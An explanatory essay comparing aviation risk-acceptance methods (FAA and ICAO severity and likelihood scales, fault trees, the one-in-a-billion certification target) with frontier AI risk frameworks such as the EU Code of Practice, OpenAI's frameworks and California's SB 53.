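# Deciding when a risk is acceptable: aviation risk matrices and ALARP compared with frontier AI

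## What it means to accept a risk

Risk acceptance is an authorized person's decision to go ahead with an activity knowing that some risk remains. Civil aviation has a formal procedure for this decision. Staff identify what could go wrong, estimate how bad and how frequent the result would be, look for ways to reduce the risk, check the remaining risk against a rule, and ask a manager to accept or reject it. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) face a similar decision when they consider whether to train a model, release it or keep it on the market, but they have far fewer past events to learn from.

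Neither field aims at zero risk. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, treats hazards as an inevitable part of flying. Its *Safety Management Manual* (2018) gives a partly economic reason for accepting some risk. Managers have to spend enough on protection to avoid an accident, but not so much that the firm goes bankrupt.

### From hazard to decision

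Suppose an airline learns that a batch of its landing-gear struts, the legs that carry the aircraft's weight at touchdown, was made weaker than the design requires. In a hard landing, one of them could collapse. The case and its figures are invented, but the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), uses gear collapse from a hard landing as an example in its *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), an order that tells its offices how to assess hazards.

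The **hazard** is the weak strut. A hazard is a condition or object that could cause or contribute to harm, and it can exist for years without hurting anyone. The collapse, the slide off the runway and the injuries are its outcomes. ICAO warns that people often confuse hazards with their outcomes. For example, a runway overrun is a possible outcome, and the hazard may be a contaminated runway. Naming the hazard first helps because one hazard usually has several outcomes, and an analyst who starts from the most vivid one may miss the others.

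Each outcome has a severity, which is how bad it would be, and a likelihood, which is how often to expect it. The FAA classes a collapse that substantially damages the aircraft but leaves nobody badly hurt as "Major", and one that kills three people as "Catastrophic". Likelihood is measured per unit of exposure, the amount of activity over which analysts count events. The FAA normally uses flight hours, but here it recommends counting flights, because the strut can fail only at touchdown and hours in cruise do not add to the danger of a collapse. The choice matters because one aircraft may land once in twelve hours and another twelve times in one hour. Suppose the airline's engineers expect one collapse with substantial damage per million flights, and one with several deaths per hundred million.

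**Risk** is the predicted severity and likelihood of a hazard's outcomes. ICAO and the FAA define it in nearly the same words, and so do people who write about AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, adopts the standard formula from product safety, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The weak strut becomes a risk in this sense only once somebody has worked out what it could do and how often. If the affected aircraft make 500,000 flights a year, the airline should expect a damaging collapse about every two years.

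Mitigation is whatever reduces the severity or the likelihood. The airline could inspect the gear after every hard landing or replace the whole batch. The risk that remains after mitigation is the **residual risk**. At the planning stage, analysts forecast it as if the new controls were already in place. If the engineers predict that replacement will cut damaging collapses to one per fifty million flights, the expected interval between them grows from two years to a century at the same level of traffic. The FAA also requires analysts to check that the remedy creates no new hazards, such as a wrongly fitted strut. Where the predicted residual risk is still medium or high, the FAA recommends a monitoring plan with measurable targets, since the forecast may be wrong.

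The **acceptance criterion** is the rule, set beforehand, for when a risk may be accepted. If the airline's rule allows damage of this kind at most once in ten million flights, the present risk fails and the predicted residual risk passes. FAA staff often use a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood, to determine whether a risk is acceptable. When a risk fails, they redesign the controls and repeat the analysis.

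The FAA defines **risk acceptance** as a management official's decision to authorise the operation without additional mitigation. Replacing the struts may take a year, and the aircraft will keep flying with the old ones unless management grounds them. Under the FAA's order, managers who know of the risk and let the operation continue have accepted it until the mitigations are in place, whether or not anybody signs. A signature records the acceptance, and it is a condition of going ahead only for planned changes, such as a switch to a new strut supplier.

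The same vocabulary applies to AI models, though imperfectly. If a model can give competent help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, that capability is the hazard and an attack is the outcome. Typical mitigations include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. The residual risk is the likelihood and scale of attacks with those measures in place.

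Touzet and colleagues object that published attempts to estimate AI risk largely stop at measuring what a model can do. A capability score is only one input to a risk estimate, because harm also depends on who wants to cause it, what they attack and which steps lie between the model's answer and the damage. In the airline's case, this would be like testing the strut in a laboratory without asking how often pilots land hard. The two fields also differ in how they treat intent. ICAO limits "safety" to unintended events and classes malicious acts as "security". Some of the gravest AI hazards are dangerous largely because people may exploit them, and a determined attacker will look for a way around the mitigation.

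### Estimate, limit and decision

When someone calls a risk acceptable, they may mean that it is small, that it is below a limit, or that they are willing to run it. These claims rest on different grounds. Estimating a risk is an empirical task, and further evidence can show that engineers got it wrong. Setting the limit is a value judgement, because strength tests cannot determine how many collapses per ten million flights the public should tolerate. Deciding to proceed takes authority, and the person who decides may weigh matters that the estimate and the limit leave out, such as the cost of grounding a fleet.

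The FAA largely separates assessing a risk, deciding whether to accept it, and setting the limits for acceptance. Teams assess the risk, and management decides whether to accept it. The FAA derived the boundaries in its risk matrices from accident data and issued them as a minimum standard before any particular case arose.

A manager may refuse a risk that meets the criterion, since nothing in the order compels an official to accept a risk. The FAA may also allow a risk that doesn't meet it. Sometimes operators discover a fault in service that would have kept the aircraft from being approved, and the FAA allows the higher risk to continue while engineers work on a fix. As a regulator, it may also lack the legal power to reduce a risk to an acceptable level, or a fix cheap enough to justify a rule. It must then document the analysis, apply the controls it does have and monitor the hazard.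 Allowing these exceptions is realistic, but it weakens the limit unless they have firm deadlines, and the FAA leaves each of its offices to write its own procedures for periods of higher risk.

In AI, estimating a risk is less clearly separated from deciding whether to accept it. Touzet and colleagues only model the risks and deliberately leave policymakers to set the tolerable level. They sketch an arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with thresholds that society has set in advance. In current European practice, however, the developer estimates the risk, chooses the criterion for accepting it and makes the decision.

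### Who writes the rules, and whom they bind

A safety management system (SMS) is the set of structures, lines of accountability, policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage safety. The FAA's version has four components: safety policy, safety risk management (which includes risk acceptance), safety assurance (checking that the controls work) and safety promotion. ICAO sets international standards for governments, which must in turn require airlines, airports, manufacturers and other providers to run an SMS. According to ICAO's *Standards and Recommended Practices*, its Council adopted a single set of safety management standards, Annex 19, in February 2013, combining provisions from six earlier annexes. The latest revision, described in ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), applies from 26 November 2026. The FAA writes and enforces the American rules, and it also runs air traffic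 control, so it has operational risks of its own. Its 2023 order binds only its own offices, and airlines do their own risk management. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, certifies aircraft designs and monitors how national authorities apply the rules.

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The developer applies the framework to its own models and can revise it, so it is bound only by its own promise unless a law or code gives the framework further force. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") gives frameworks that force for the companies that sign it. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, and the Commission published the final text in July 2025. The safety and security chapter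 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commits signatories to write a framework, follow it, and give access to it to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing general-purpose models. The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply to every provider of such a model on the EU market. Signing is one way to show compliance, though it isn't conclusive proof. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties.

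### The two procedures side by side

Under the Code, a developer follows much the same steps as in an aviation procedure, but the two differ in who supplies the content of each step and what they base it on.

| Step | FAA order | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | A team describes the system and lists hazards and their outcomes | The developer takes a fixed list of systemic risks and adds any others it finds |
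| Estimate | A severity class, and a probability per flight hour | Probability and severity of harm, in words or numbers, in a format the developer chooses |
| Criterion | A common matrix with boundaries drawn from accident data | Mainly tiers of model capability, which the developer defines and justifies |
| Mitigate | Add controls and recalculate until the predicted residual risk meets the criterion | Add safeguards and reassess until the developer finds the risk acceptable |
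| Decide | A manager whose required rank rises with the risk | The developer, which assigns responsibility within its own organisation |

The difference between aviation and frontier AI is one of degree. FAA offices may use their own methods for problems that stay within one office, and the common matrix is mainly for problems that cross between offices. Aviation also does not always base likelihoods on numbers. ICAO's sample likelihood scale uses only phrases such as "Unlikely to occur, but possible", and the FAA permits expert judgement where calculation and records are missing, although an analysis that rests largely on judgement may not assign the lowest likelihood class. But aviation has a large and steady volume of activity. US airlines flew about nine million flights a year between 2009 and 2018, so an event that happens once in a million flights would occur several times a year. AI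 developers have no comparable record of catastrophes or of the steps that lead to one.

The Code also limits the developer's freedom. The developer's capability tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The developer must add a safety margin for error and change. Its report to the AI Office must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. These requirements let others examine the company's reasoning, but they don't specify how much risk is too much, which the FAA's matrix does in advance.

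### "Acceptable", "tolerable" and "safe"

ICAO and the FAA use the word "acceptable" differently. ICAO sorts risks into intolerable, tolerable and acceptable. An intolerable risk calls for immediate mitigation or an end to the activity. An activity with a tolerable risk may continue based on its mitigations, possibly after a management decision, and an acceptable risk needs no further work. The FAA sorts risks into low, medium and high, and it calls medium risks acceptable without additional mitigation, although somebody must track them. An FAA office may therefore accept a risk that an airline following ICAO's example would label tolerable. The wording differs more sharply for the highest risks. ICAO describes intolerable risks as "unacceptable under any circumstances", whereas the FAA requires mitigation of high risks but still allows its most senior managers to accept them.

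The Code has no category between acceptable and unacceptable. A developer judges a systemic risk by its own criteria and commits to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. ICAO and the FAA both define safety as a state in which risk is at an acceptable level, so what counts as "safe" depends on the criterion for acceptable risk. The Code's term "similarly safe or safer model" compares one model with another and doesn't set an absolute level of safety.

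From here on, an "acceptable" risk is one that meets a stated criterion, and it always matters whose criterion it is. "Tolerable" refers only to risks in the middle region, which an operator may run if it controls and reduces them. "Accepted" means that someone with authority has decided to proceed. A manager can turn down a proposal whose risk is acceptable, and an airline can accept a risk that is not, as with the old struts in the months before the new ones arrive. "Safe" means whatever the document under discussion defines it to mean, and on its own it never means free of risk.

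## Severity: aviation's graded classes and AI's single "severe harm" line

Aviation regulators sort outcomes into classes by severity, and the class helps determine how rare an outcome must be for the risk to be acceptable. AI developers and lawmakers mostly set a single threshold, at a very high level of harm, and ask whether a model could help cause harm above it.

### The FAA's five classes

The FAA order on safety risk management has five severity classes, numbered from 5 (Minimal) to 1 (Catastrophic). An effect belongs to a class if it meets any one of the conditions listed for that class.

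| Class | Harm to people | Damage to aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal (5) | Negligible safety effect | Negligible safety effect |
| Minor (4) | 1–2 minor injuries | Minor damage to a crewed aircraft, or substantial damage to an uncrewed one of at least 55 pounds |
| Major (3) | 1–2 serious injuries, or 3 or more minor ones | Substantial damage to a crewed aircraft, or loss of an uncrewed one of at least 55 pounds |
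| Hazardous (2) | 1–2 deaths without loss of a crewed aircraft, or 3 or more serious injuries | Loss of a crewed aircraft without deaths |
| Catastrophic (1) | 3 or more deaths | Loss of a crewed aircraft with at least 1 death |

The severity class depends on more than the number of deaths. A single death is Hazardous if a ramp worker dies beside an undamaged airliner, but Catastrophic if a private pilot dies in the wreck of a light aircraft.

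When the FAA revised the order in 2023, it rewrote the classes to make them mutually exclusive (no effect falls into two of them) and collectively exhaustive (every effect falls into one). Analysts give each class its own probability, so a gear collapse that counted as both Major and Hazardous would be counted twice, and one that fell into a gap between classes would be left out. When a risk lies near a boundary, the FAA advises teams to consider adding the probability of the effect to the probabilities of all worse effects. The sum is the chance of harm at least that bad, and it would be too high if the classes overlapped. The airline with the weak landing-gear struts expected one damaging collapse per million flights and one deadly collapse per hundred million, which add up to 1.01 per million flights.

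The FAA's claim needs two qualifications. First, an accident with one death and four minor injuries meets one condition for Hazardous and another for Major, so the classes are mutually exclusive only if analysts always choose the most severe class that applies. Second, the scale is exhaustive only for harm to people and aircraft. A fire that destroys an empty hangar with no aircraft inside fits only Minimal, whatever the building cost, because the table doesn't include financial loss.

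### Two other aviation scales

ICAO also uses five classes, from Negligible to Catastrophic, which it presents in its 2018 manual only as an example for organisations to adapt. That edition was still the one offered in ICAO's *Guidance Material* in mid-2026. The loss of an aircraft that burns out on the ground with nobody aboard is Catastrophic in ICAO's table but Hazardous in the FAA's. ICAO puts "multiple deaths" in the top class without giving a number, and "serious injury" in the class below, so a single death has no obvious place. This gap is awkward because ICAO tells assessors in the same manual to distinguish loss of life from lesser consequences.

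ICAO also grades events that hurt nobody. If a crew is so overloaded that they cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately, the event is Hazardous even if the flight lands normally. Under the FAA order, analysts may use such an event as evidence of how often worse ones will follow, but they assign the severity class based on the injuries and damage they predict.

The FAA uses a different scale when it certifies the systems of transport aircraft, the category that includes airliners. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular that explains how manufacturers can show compliance, sorts "failure conditions" into no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. It describes each class by its effects on the aeroplane, the people aboard and the flight crew. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's workload. A hazardous one may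 leave the crew unable to do their job reliably, or kill a small number of people other than the flight crew. A catastrophic one causes multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

In the circular, "multiple" means two or more, so two passenger deaths in an aircraft that lands safely are catastrophic in certification. The FAA's risk management order classes the same event as only Hazardous. An analyst who assumes "catastrophic" means the same in both FAA documents will sometimes assign the wrong class.

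Manufacturers don't always need to count deaths, though. The circular treats any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, unless other guidance makes an exception. Failures of a passenger entertainment system should have no safety effect, so its maker mainly has to show that it doesn't disturb systems that affect safety. The low classes let engineers justify spending less effort on low-stakes equipment.

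### Where the AI documents draw the line

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the term "catastrophic risk" for economic damage of the same order or for the death or severe harm of "many individuals". It also expressly included existential risk, which the 2025 definition does not name. The definition may change again, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, still applied the existing framework to a new model.

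OpenAI also has a lower line. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's line is at least 100 times higher in money and at least 20 times higher in deaths. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. It still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

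The lower figures follow California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" counts deaths and serious injuries together, although OpenAI mentions only fatalities. An incident that badly injured 60 people and killed none would therefore meet the casualty threshold. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's.

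Not all other developers give numbers. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "severe harm" without giving a number. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from 2025, gives no number either and describes catastrophic outcomes as devastating, large-scale and potentially irreversible harm to humanity.

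Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, which the AI Office reprints in the Code, defines systemic risk by three features, none of them numerical. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model.

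| Document | Term | Deaths or injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA order | Catastrophic | 3 deaths, or 1 with loss of a crewed aircraft | None |
| ICAO manual | Catastrophic | "Multiple deaths" | None, but destroyed aircraft or equipment qualifies |
| FAA certification circular | Catastrophic | 2 deaths | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
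| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | More than 50 deaths in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| New York, RAISE Act (as passed in 2025) | Critical harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion |
| Anthropic (2023 policy) | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example |
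| Google DeepMind (2025) | Severe harm | No number | No number |
| Meta (2025) | Catastrophic outcomes | No number | No number |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No number | No number |

The definitions that use figures can be met by either a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage. If one treats the two thresholds as equally bad, California's definition implies $20 million per death or serious injury, and OpenAI's higher thresholds imply roughly $100 million per death (2,000 deaths against $200 billion). The drafters probably didn't intend to set a price and seem to have picked round numbers that sound about equally alarming. That is reasonable for deciding what a policy covers but would be a poor basis for comparing two risks.

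In Appendix 1.4 of the Code the drafters specify four systemic risks that every signatory must consider:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model makes attacks or accidents easier or worse.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
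- Harmful manipulation, meaning the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

These are kinds of harm, and the list doesn't rank them or set a size at which each becomes severe.

### Four outcomes on both scales

Four hypothetical cases show where each scale stops distinguishing between harms. In the first, an accident kills three people. In the second, a cyberattack shuts down a hospital group's computers for a week and costs the group $100 million, but nobody can trace a patient's death to it. In the third, an engineered disease kills 10,000 people. In the fourth, people permanently lose control of a very capable AI system that has not yet hurt anyone.

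| Outcome | FAA order | OpenAI's severe harm | California's line | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three deaths | Catastrophic | Below | Below | No count; unlikely to qualify without wider reach |
| Hospital outage | Nothing above Minimal | Below | Below | May qualify as cyber offence |
| 10,000 deaths | Catastrophic | Above | Above | Qualifies if specific to advanced models |
| Permanent loss of control | Nothing above Minimal until harm is expected | Above only if mass harm is expected | A listed route, but deaths, injuries or losses must follow | A specified risk in its own right |

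The FAA's scale puts the three deaths and the hospital outage in different classes, and would put a broken wrist in a third. But three deaths and 10,000 deaths fall in the same class. The engineered disease crosses OpenAI's line, while the fatal accident, the outage and a disaster that killed 900 all fall below it. California's line is lower, so a disaster with 900 deaths crosses it, but the fatal accident and the outage still fall below.

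The outage fits the aviation table badly because the table was not designed for hospitals. If investigators could trace three deaths to delayed treatment, the outcome would be Catastrophic by analogy, and the classification would depend more on epidemiologists than on engineers. The outage fits the EU's list better because the list includes attacks on critical infrastructure, but the assessor still has to judge whether one hospital group is a large enough target.

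By a literal count, loss of control of an AI system is Minimal until somebody gets hurt, yet few people would call it minor. In aircraft certification, engineers class a failure that makes continued safe flight and landing impossible as catastrophic without waiting for a casualty estimate, because the aircraft can no longer avoid the worst outcome. One could treat permanent loss of control of a powerful AI system the same way, although it is much less certain that mass harm would follow than it is for an aircraft that can't land.

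### Is one high line enough?

The objection to a single line is that it leaves every harm below it ungraded. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI treats a capability as relevant to its framework only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A capability expected to cause a 900-death disaster fails the severity test just as one expected to cause a nuisance does, even if the disaster is much more likely than the mass-casualty attacks that pass.

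Lesser harms can also add up. Fifty hospital outages at $100 million each would cost $5 billion, but if they were separate incidents, none would reach California's $1 billion threshold. An aviation analyst would classify each outage by severity and then notice that outages of that class happen far too often. A system with a single threshold has no lower class in which to record that frequency.

OpenAI replies that its framework covers only the most extreme risks. It says that its wider safety measures address many harms below the line, and that it sets the line high so that the worst risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". This argument has some merit, because a team that had to grade every fraud, insult and faulty answer on the same scale as a pandemic could easily spend its time on the frequent cases. Aviation also divides the work, since FAA offices may use their own methods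 for internal problems.

But the reply holds only if the lesser harms have criteria of their own somewhere else. An FAA office that uses another method still has to assess the risk. For AI, the lower line in OpenAI's 2026 document, which came from legislation, covers some of the gap. The same document contains grades, but they describe what a model can do. In the tiers for biological and chemical weapons, a model that can help a novice create a known threat moves up when it can also help an expert create a dangerous new one. The tiers are not a severity scale, because a known pathogen in the hands of a novice might still kill more people than a new one.

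A developer could keep the high line and add two or three classes below it. Classes starting at, say, three deaths, 50 and several thousand would distinguish every death toll in the examples above. This would require more assessment work, and the lower classes would need a limit on what counts as the model's contribution, since people already commit fraud and cyberattacks without AI.

### Harms that nobody can count in deaths

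Manipulation is hard to place on either kind of scale. A campaign that uses a model to mislead millions of voters could change who governs a country without killing anyone or destroying any property. The Code lists manipulation beside biological weapons because it could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

OpenAI has been reluctant to treat it that way. When it revised the Preparedness Framework in 2025, it left these risks to its terms of service, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring after release, as Fortune (2025) reported. A year later it included harmful manipulation among the systemic risks in its Frontier Governance Framework, but called its approach "exploratory" and set no levels. It estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three categories. The company argues that monitoring a model in use works better against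 influence operations than testing it before release. That may be true, but a developer that relies on monitoring still has to judge how bad the harm would be and which campaigns are grave enough to justify withdrawing a feature.

Aviation's severity scales don't rely only on casualties. ICAO's assessors and certification engineers both use verbal descriptions to grade lost safety margins and overworked crews. Assessors could grade manipulation in a similar way, by how many people a campaign reaches, how far it changes their decisions, and whether anyone can undo the result. The Code lists the model's reach, the speed of the harm and the difficulty of reversing it among the characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, but it uses them to identify risks, not to grade them.

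Aviation engineers know why an overloaded crew is dangerous, and they can check the effects of a failure in a simulator or a test flight. But nobody has an equally tested account of how a given amount of online persuasion changes an election result. Descriptive severity classes for manipulation would be easy to write, but two honest assessors might often disagree about which one applied.

### Outcomes with no upper bound

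Aviation's top class, Catastrophic, is also open-ended. An accident with three deaths and one with 300 get the same label, but this causes little trouble because the number of people aboard and under the flight path limits the toll. The worst ordinary airline accident is perhaps a few hundred times as deadly as the mildest Catastrophic one.

OpenAI's "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths and runs up to everyone alive. Between 3,000 deaths and 8 billion there is a factor of more than two and a half million. Suppose that two models each carry a one-in-a-million chance of severe harm, and that the harm would be 10,000 deaths in one case and human extinction in the other. Multiplying probability by deaths gives an expected toll of 0.01 for one and 8,000 for the other, before counting any future generations. Both risks have the same severity label and the same likelihood, so a scheme that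 looked only at those would treat them alike. (Severity without a bound also causes trouble for ALARP, which weighs the cost of reducing a risk against the benefit.)

The obvious fix is to add a class above "severe" for harm from which humanity could not recover. None of the current definitions quite provides one. OpenAI's 2023 wording put existential risk in the same category as large economic losses. Its later test accepts harm that is either immediate or irreversible, so a terrible event can qualify whether or not society could recover from it. The Code mentions permanent, irreversible change only as a contributing characteristic. The new class would be harder to assign than a count of deaths, because assessors would have no earlier case to consult when judging whether recovery was possible.

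## Likelihood in aviation: where the numbers come from

Aviation analysts estimate likelihood by counting events that are frequent enough, calculating the probability of rarer ones, and asking experts when they can do neither. The smallest figures come almost entirely from calculation and rest on assumptions that nobody can realistically test.

### The FAA's seven bands

The FAA's safety risk management order, Order 8040.4C, divides likelihood into seven bands and gives calendar equivalents for an activity that flies 10 million hours a year.

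| Band | Probability per flight hour | Expected interval at 10 million hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 1 in 100,000 or more | Less than 4 days |
| Infrequent (B) | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 4 days to 1 month |
| Extremely Infrequent (C) | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 month to 1 year |
| Remote (D) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 to 10 years |
| Extremely Remote (E) | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 10 to 100 years |
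| Improbable (F) | 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1 billion | 100 to 1,000 years |
| Extremely Improbable (G) | Less than 1 in 10 billion | More than 1,000 years |

Analysts multiply an hourly probability by the hours flown to get the expected number of events in a given period. In the FAA's example, an activity flies 100,000 hours a week and has a 0.00001 (10⁻⁵) chance per hour of an unwanted effect, so analysts should expect an average of one event a week. The FAA treats flight hours as independent trials, and on that assumption about 37% of weeks would pass without an event and about 26% would have two or more.

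The airline with the weak landing-gear struts estimated its risk per flight, so it has to convert that to risk per flight hour. US airlines averaged two hours per flight between 2009 and 2018, so one damaging collapse per million flights is one per two million hours, which is Extremely Infrequent. One deadly collapse per hundred million flights is Extremely Remote. The calendar column would mislead this airline because it is based on the FAA's 10 million hours a year, and the airline flies only about a million. At 10 million hours there would be five damaging collapses a year, but the airline would see one every two years.

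Engineers who certify airliners use some of the same likelihood labels for different ranges. In the FAA's certification circular, AC 25.1309-1B, an "extremely improbable" failure is one expected about once in a billion flight hours or less often. Under the order, that label applies only to likelihoods of one in 10 billion or lower.

### Calculation, observation and opinion

The FAA sorts the data behind these estimates into three classes, which it illustrates with the chance of rolling two sixes. Analytical data come from calculation (1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36). Empirical data come from observation or simulation, such as throwing the dice many times and recording the results. Judgmental data come from expert opinion. The FAA ranks calculation first because it typically has the smallest margin of error, and opinion last because experts are biased and their experience is limited.

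This ranking is sound only if the calculation describes the real system. The answer 1/36 assumes fair dice, and if the dice are loaded, throwing them can show that it is wrong. The FAA partly allows for this by asking analysts to consider whether a calculation applies to the past, present and future system, and to supplement it with other data.

The FAA doesn't let analysts assign the lowest likelihood band largely on judgement. According to its *Safety Risk Management Guidance* (2024), a handbook for assessment teams, judgement is not reliable at such low levels. Analysts can still assign the other six bands largely on judgement. A panel with no records may therefore conclude that an accident will happen once in nine billion flight hours. US airlines fly about 18 million hours a year, so that would be one accident in about 500 years.

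Nobody has experience of events that rare. An expert who has spent thirty years following an airline that flies a million hours a year has seen 30 million flight hours, which is enough to have met an event in the Remote band but probably not one in the two bands below it. Experts can reason about rarer events by breaking them into steps, but that is an informal calculation, which they could write down. The FAA also lets analysts ignore any effect with a probability below one in 100 billion, without requiring any particular class of data. In principle, a team could dismiss an effect on judgement alone before the limit on judgement applied.

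### Counting events

The basic estimate of likelihood is the number of events divided by the exposure. FAA teams count only the exposure in which the hazard could have its effect. For a hazard that exists only when pilots fly on instruments, they leave out hours flown by sight.

The events come from several kinds of record. Investigators document accidents and serious incidents. Controllers must report certain events, such as aircraft passing too close to each other, and pilots and controllers can report others voluntarily. Airlines also search data from their flight recorders for warning signs, including alarms that nobody reported. Many airlines send these data to a national programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), where a contractor removes the names and pools the results. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines,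 according to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a final accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

Accidents are usually too rare to give a useful count, so analysts look at precursors, which are near misses and lesser events that show part of the path to an accident. The FAA accepts runway incursions, losses of separation and similar events as a basis for predicting effects at every level of severity, provided that the aircraft was in imminent danger. Analysts can estimate the accident rate by multiplying how often a precursor occurs by the probability that it leads to an accident. If inspectors find one cracked strut per 10,000 flights, and engineers believe that one crack in a hundred would lead to a collapse, the estimate is one collapse per million flights. The probability of collapse is much harder to establish than the number of cracks, and any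 error in it changes the estimate in proportion.

### Combining failure rates

Engineers can often calculate the probability of an equipment failure even when they cannot observe how often it happens. They draw a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works down through the failures that could cause it. Where any one of several failures is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when these are small. Where several failures must happen together, they multiply them, as long as the failures are independent.

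Suppose an aircraft has a main hydraulic pump and a backup, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. Neither pump is unusually reliable, but together they seem to reach the edge of the FAA's lowest likelihood band.

The chance of losing both pumps can be much higher than this, even with the same individual failure rates. If mechanics check the backup only every 1,000 hours, it may have been broken for weeks when the main pump fails. On average there is a 0.5% chance that it has already failed, so the chance of losing both pumps is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 500 times the first answer. The pumps may also share a cause of failure, such as contaminated fluid. If one in a hundred main-pump failures has a cause that also disables the backup, the joint rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, 1,000 times the first answer.

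For this reason, regulators don't rely on the arithmetic alone. The FAA's certification rule for airliners forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely engineers calculate that failure to be. Under the order, FAA offices may also adjust a risk level when they find a single point of failure or a common cause.

### Why one in a billion?

The best-known number in aviation safety is the limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner, one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The reasoning appears in official certification guidance, in the FAA's AC 25.1309-1B and in EASA's counterpart, AMC 25.1309. It has four steps:

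1. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes (10⁻⁶).
2. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of those accidents, or one per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷).
3. Newly designed aircraft should do no worse, so all catastrophic system failures together may have a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour.
4. If an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and each gets an equal share, the limit for each is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

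The first two steps are rough facts about past accidents. The third is a value judgement, since regulators could have demanded a tenfold improvement instead. The fourth is a convenience that lets the engineers designing the brakes check whether they have met the target before every other system on the aircraft has been analysed.

The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions is an assumption about aircraft in general. If every condition were at the limit, an aircraft with 300 of them would have three times the intended total risk, and one with 20 would have a fifth of it. The target also covers only accidents caused by aircraft systems, which made up 10% of accidents in the historical record.

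### The test that would take 340,000 years

A manufacturer could demonstrate the one-in-a-billion rate by running the equipment for long enough without a failure. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, engineers need a test long enough that equipment with a rate of exactly λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it without failing. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so the test must last about 3/λ hours.

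Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing would take three billion hours without a failure. One unit running day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand units would need about 340. The entire US airline fleet, flying 18 million hours a year, would take more than 160 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A test of 10,000 hours, which is long for one piece of equipment, supports a rate of about three failures per 10,000 hours at best.

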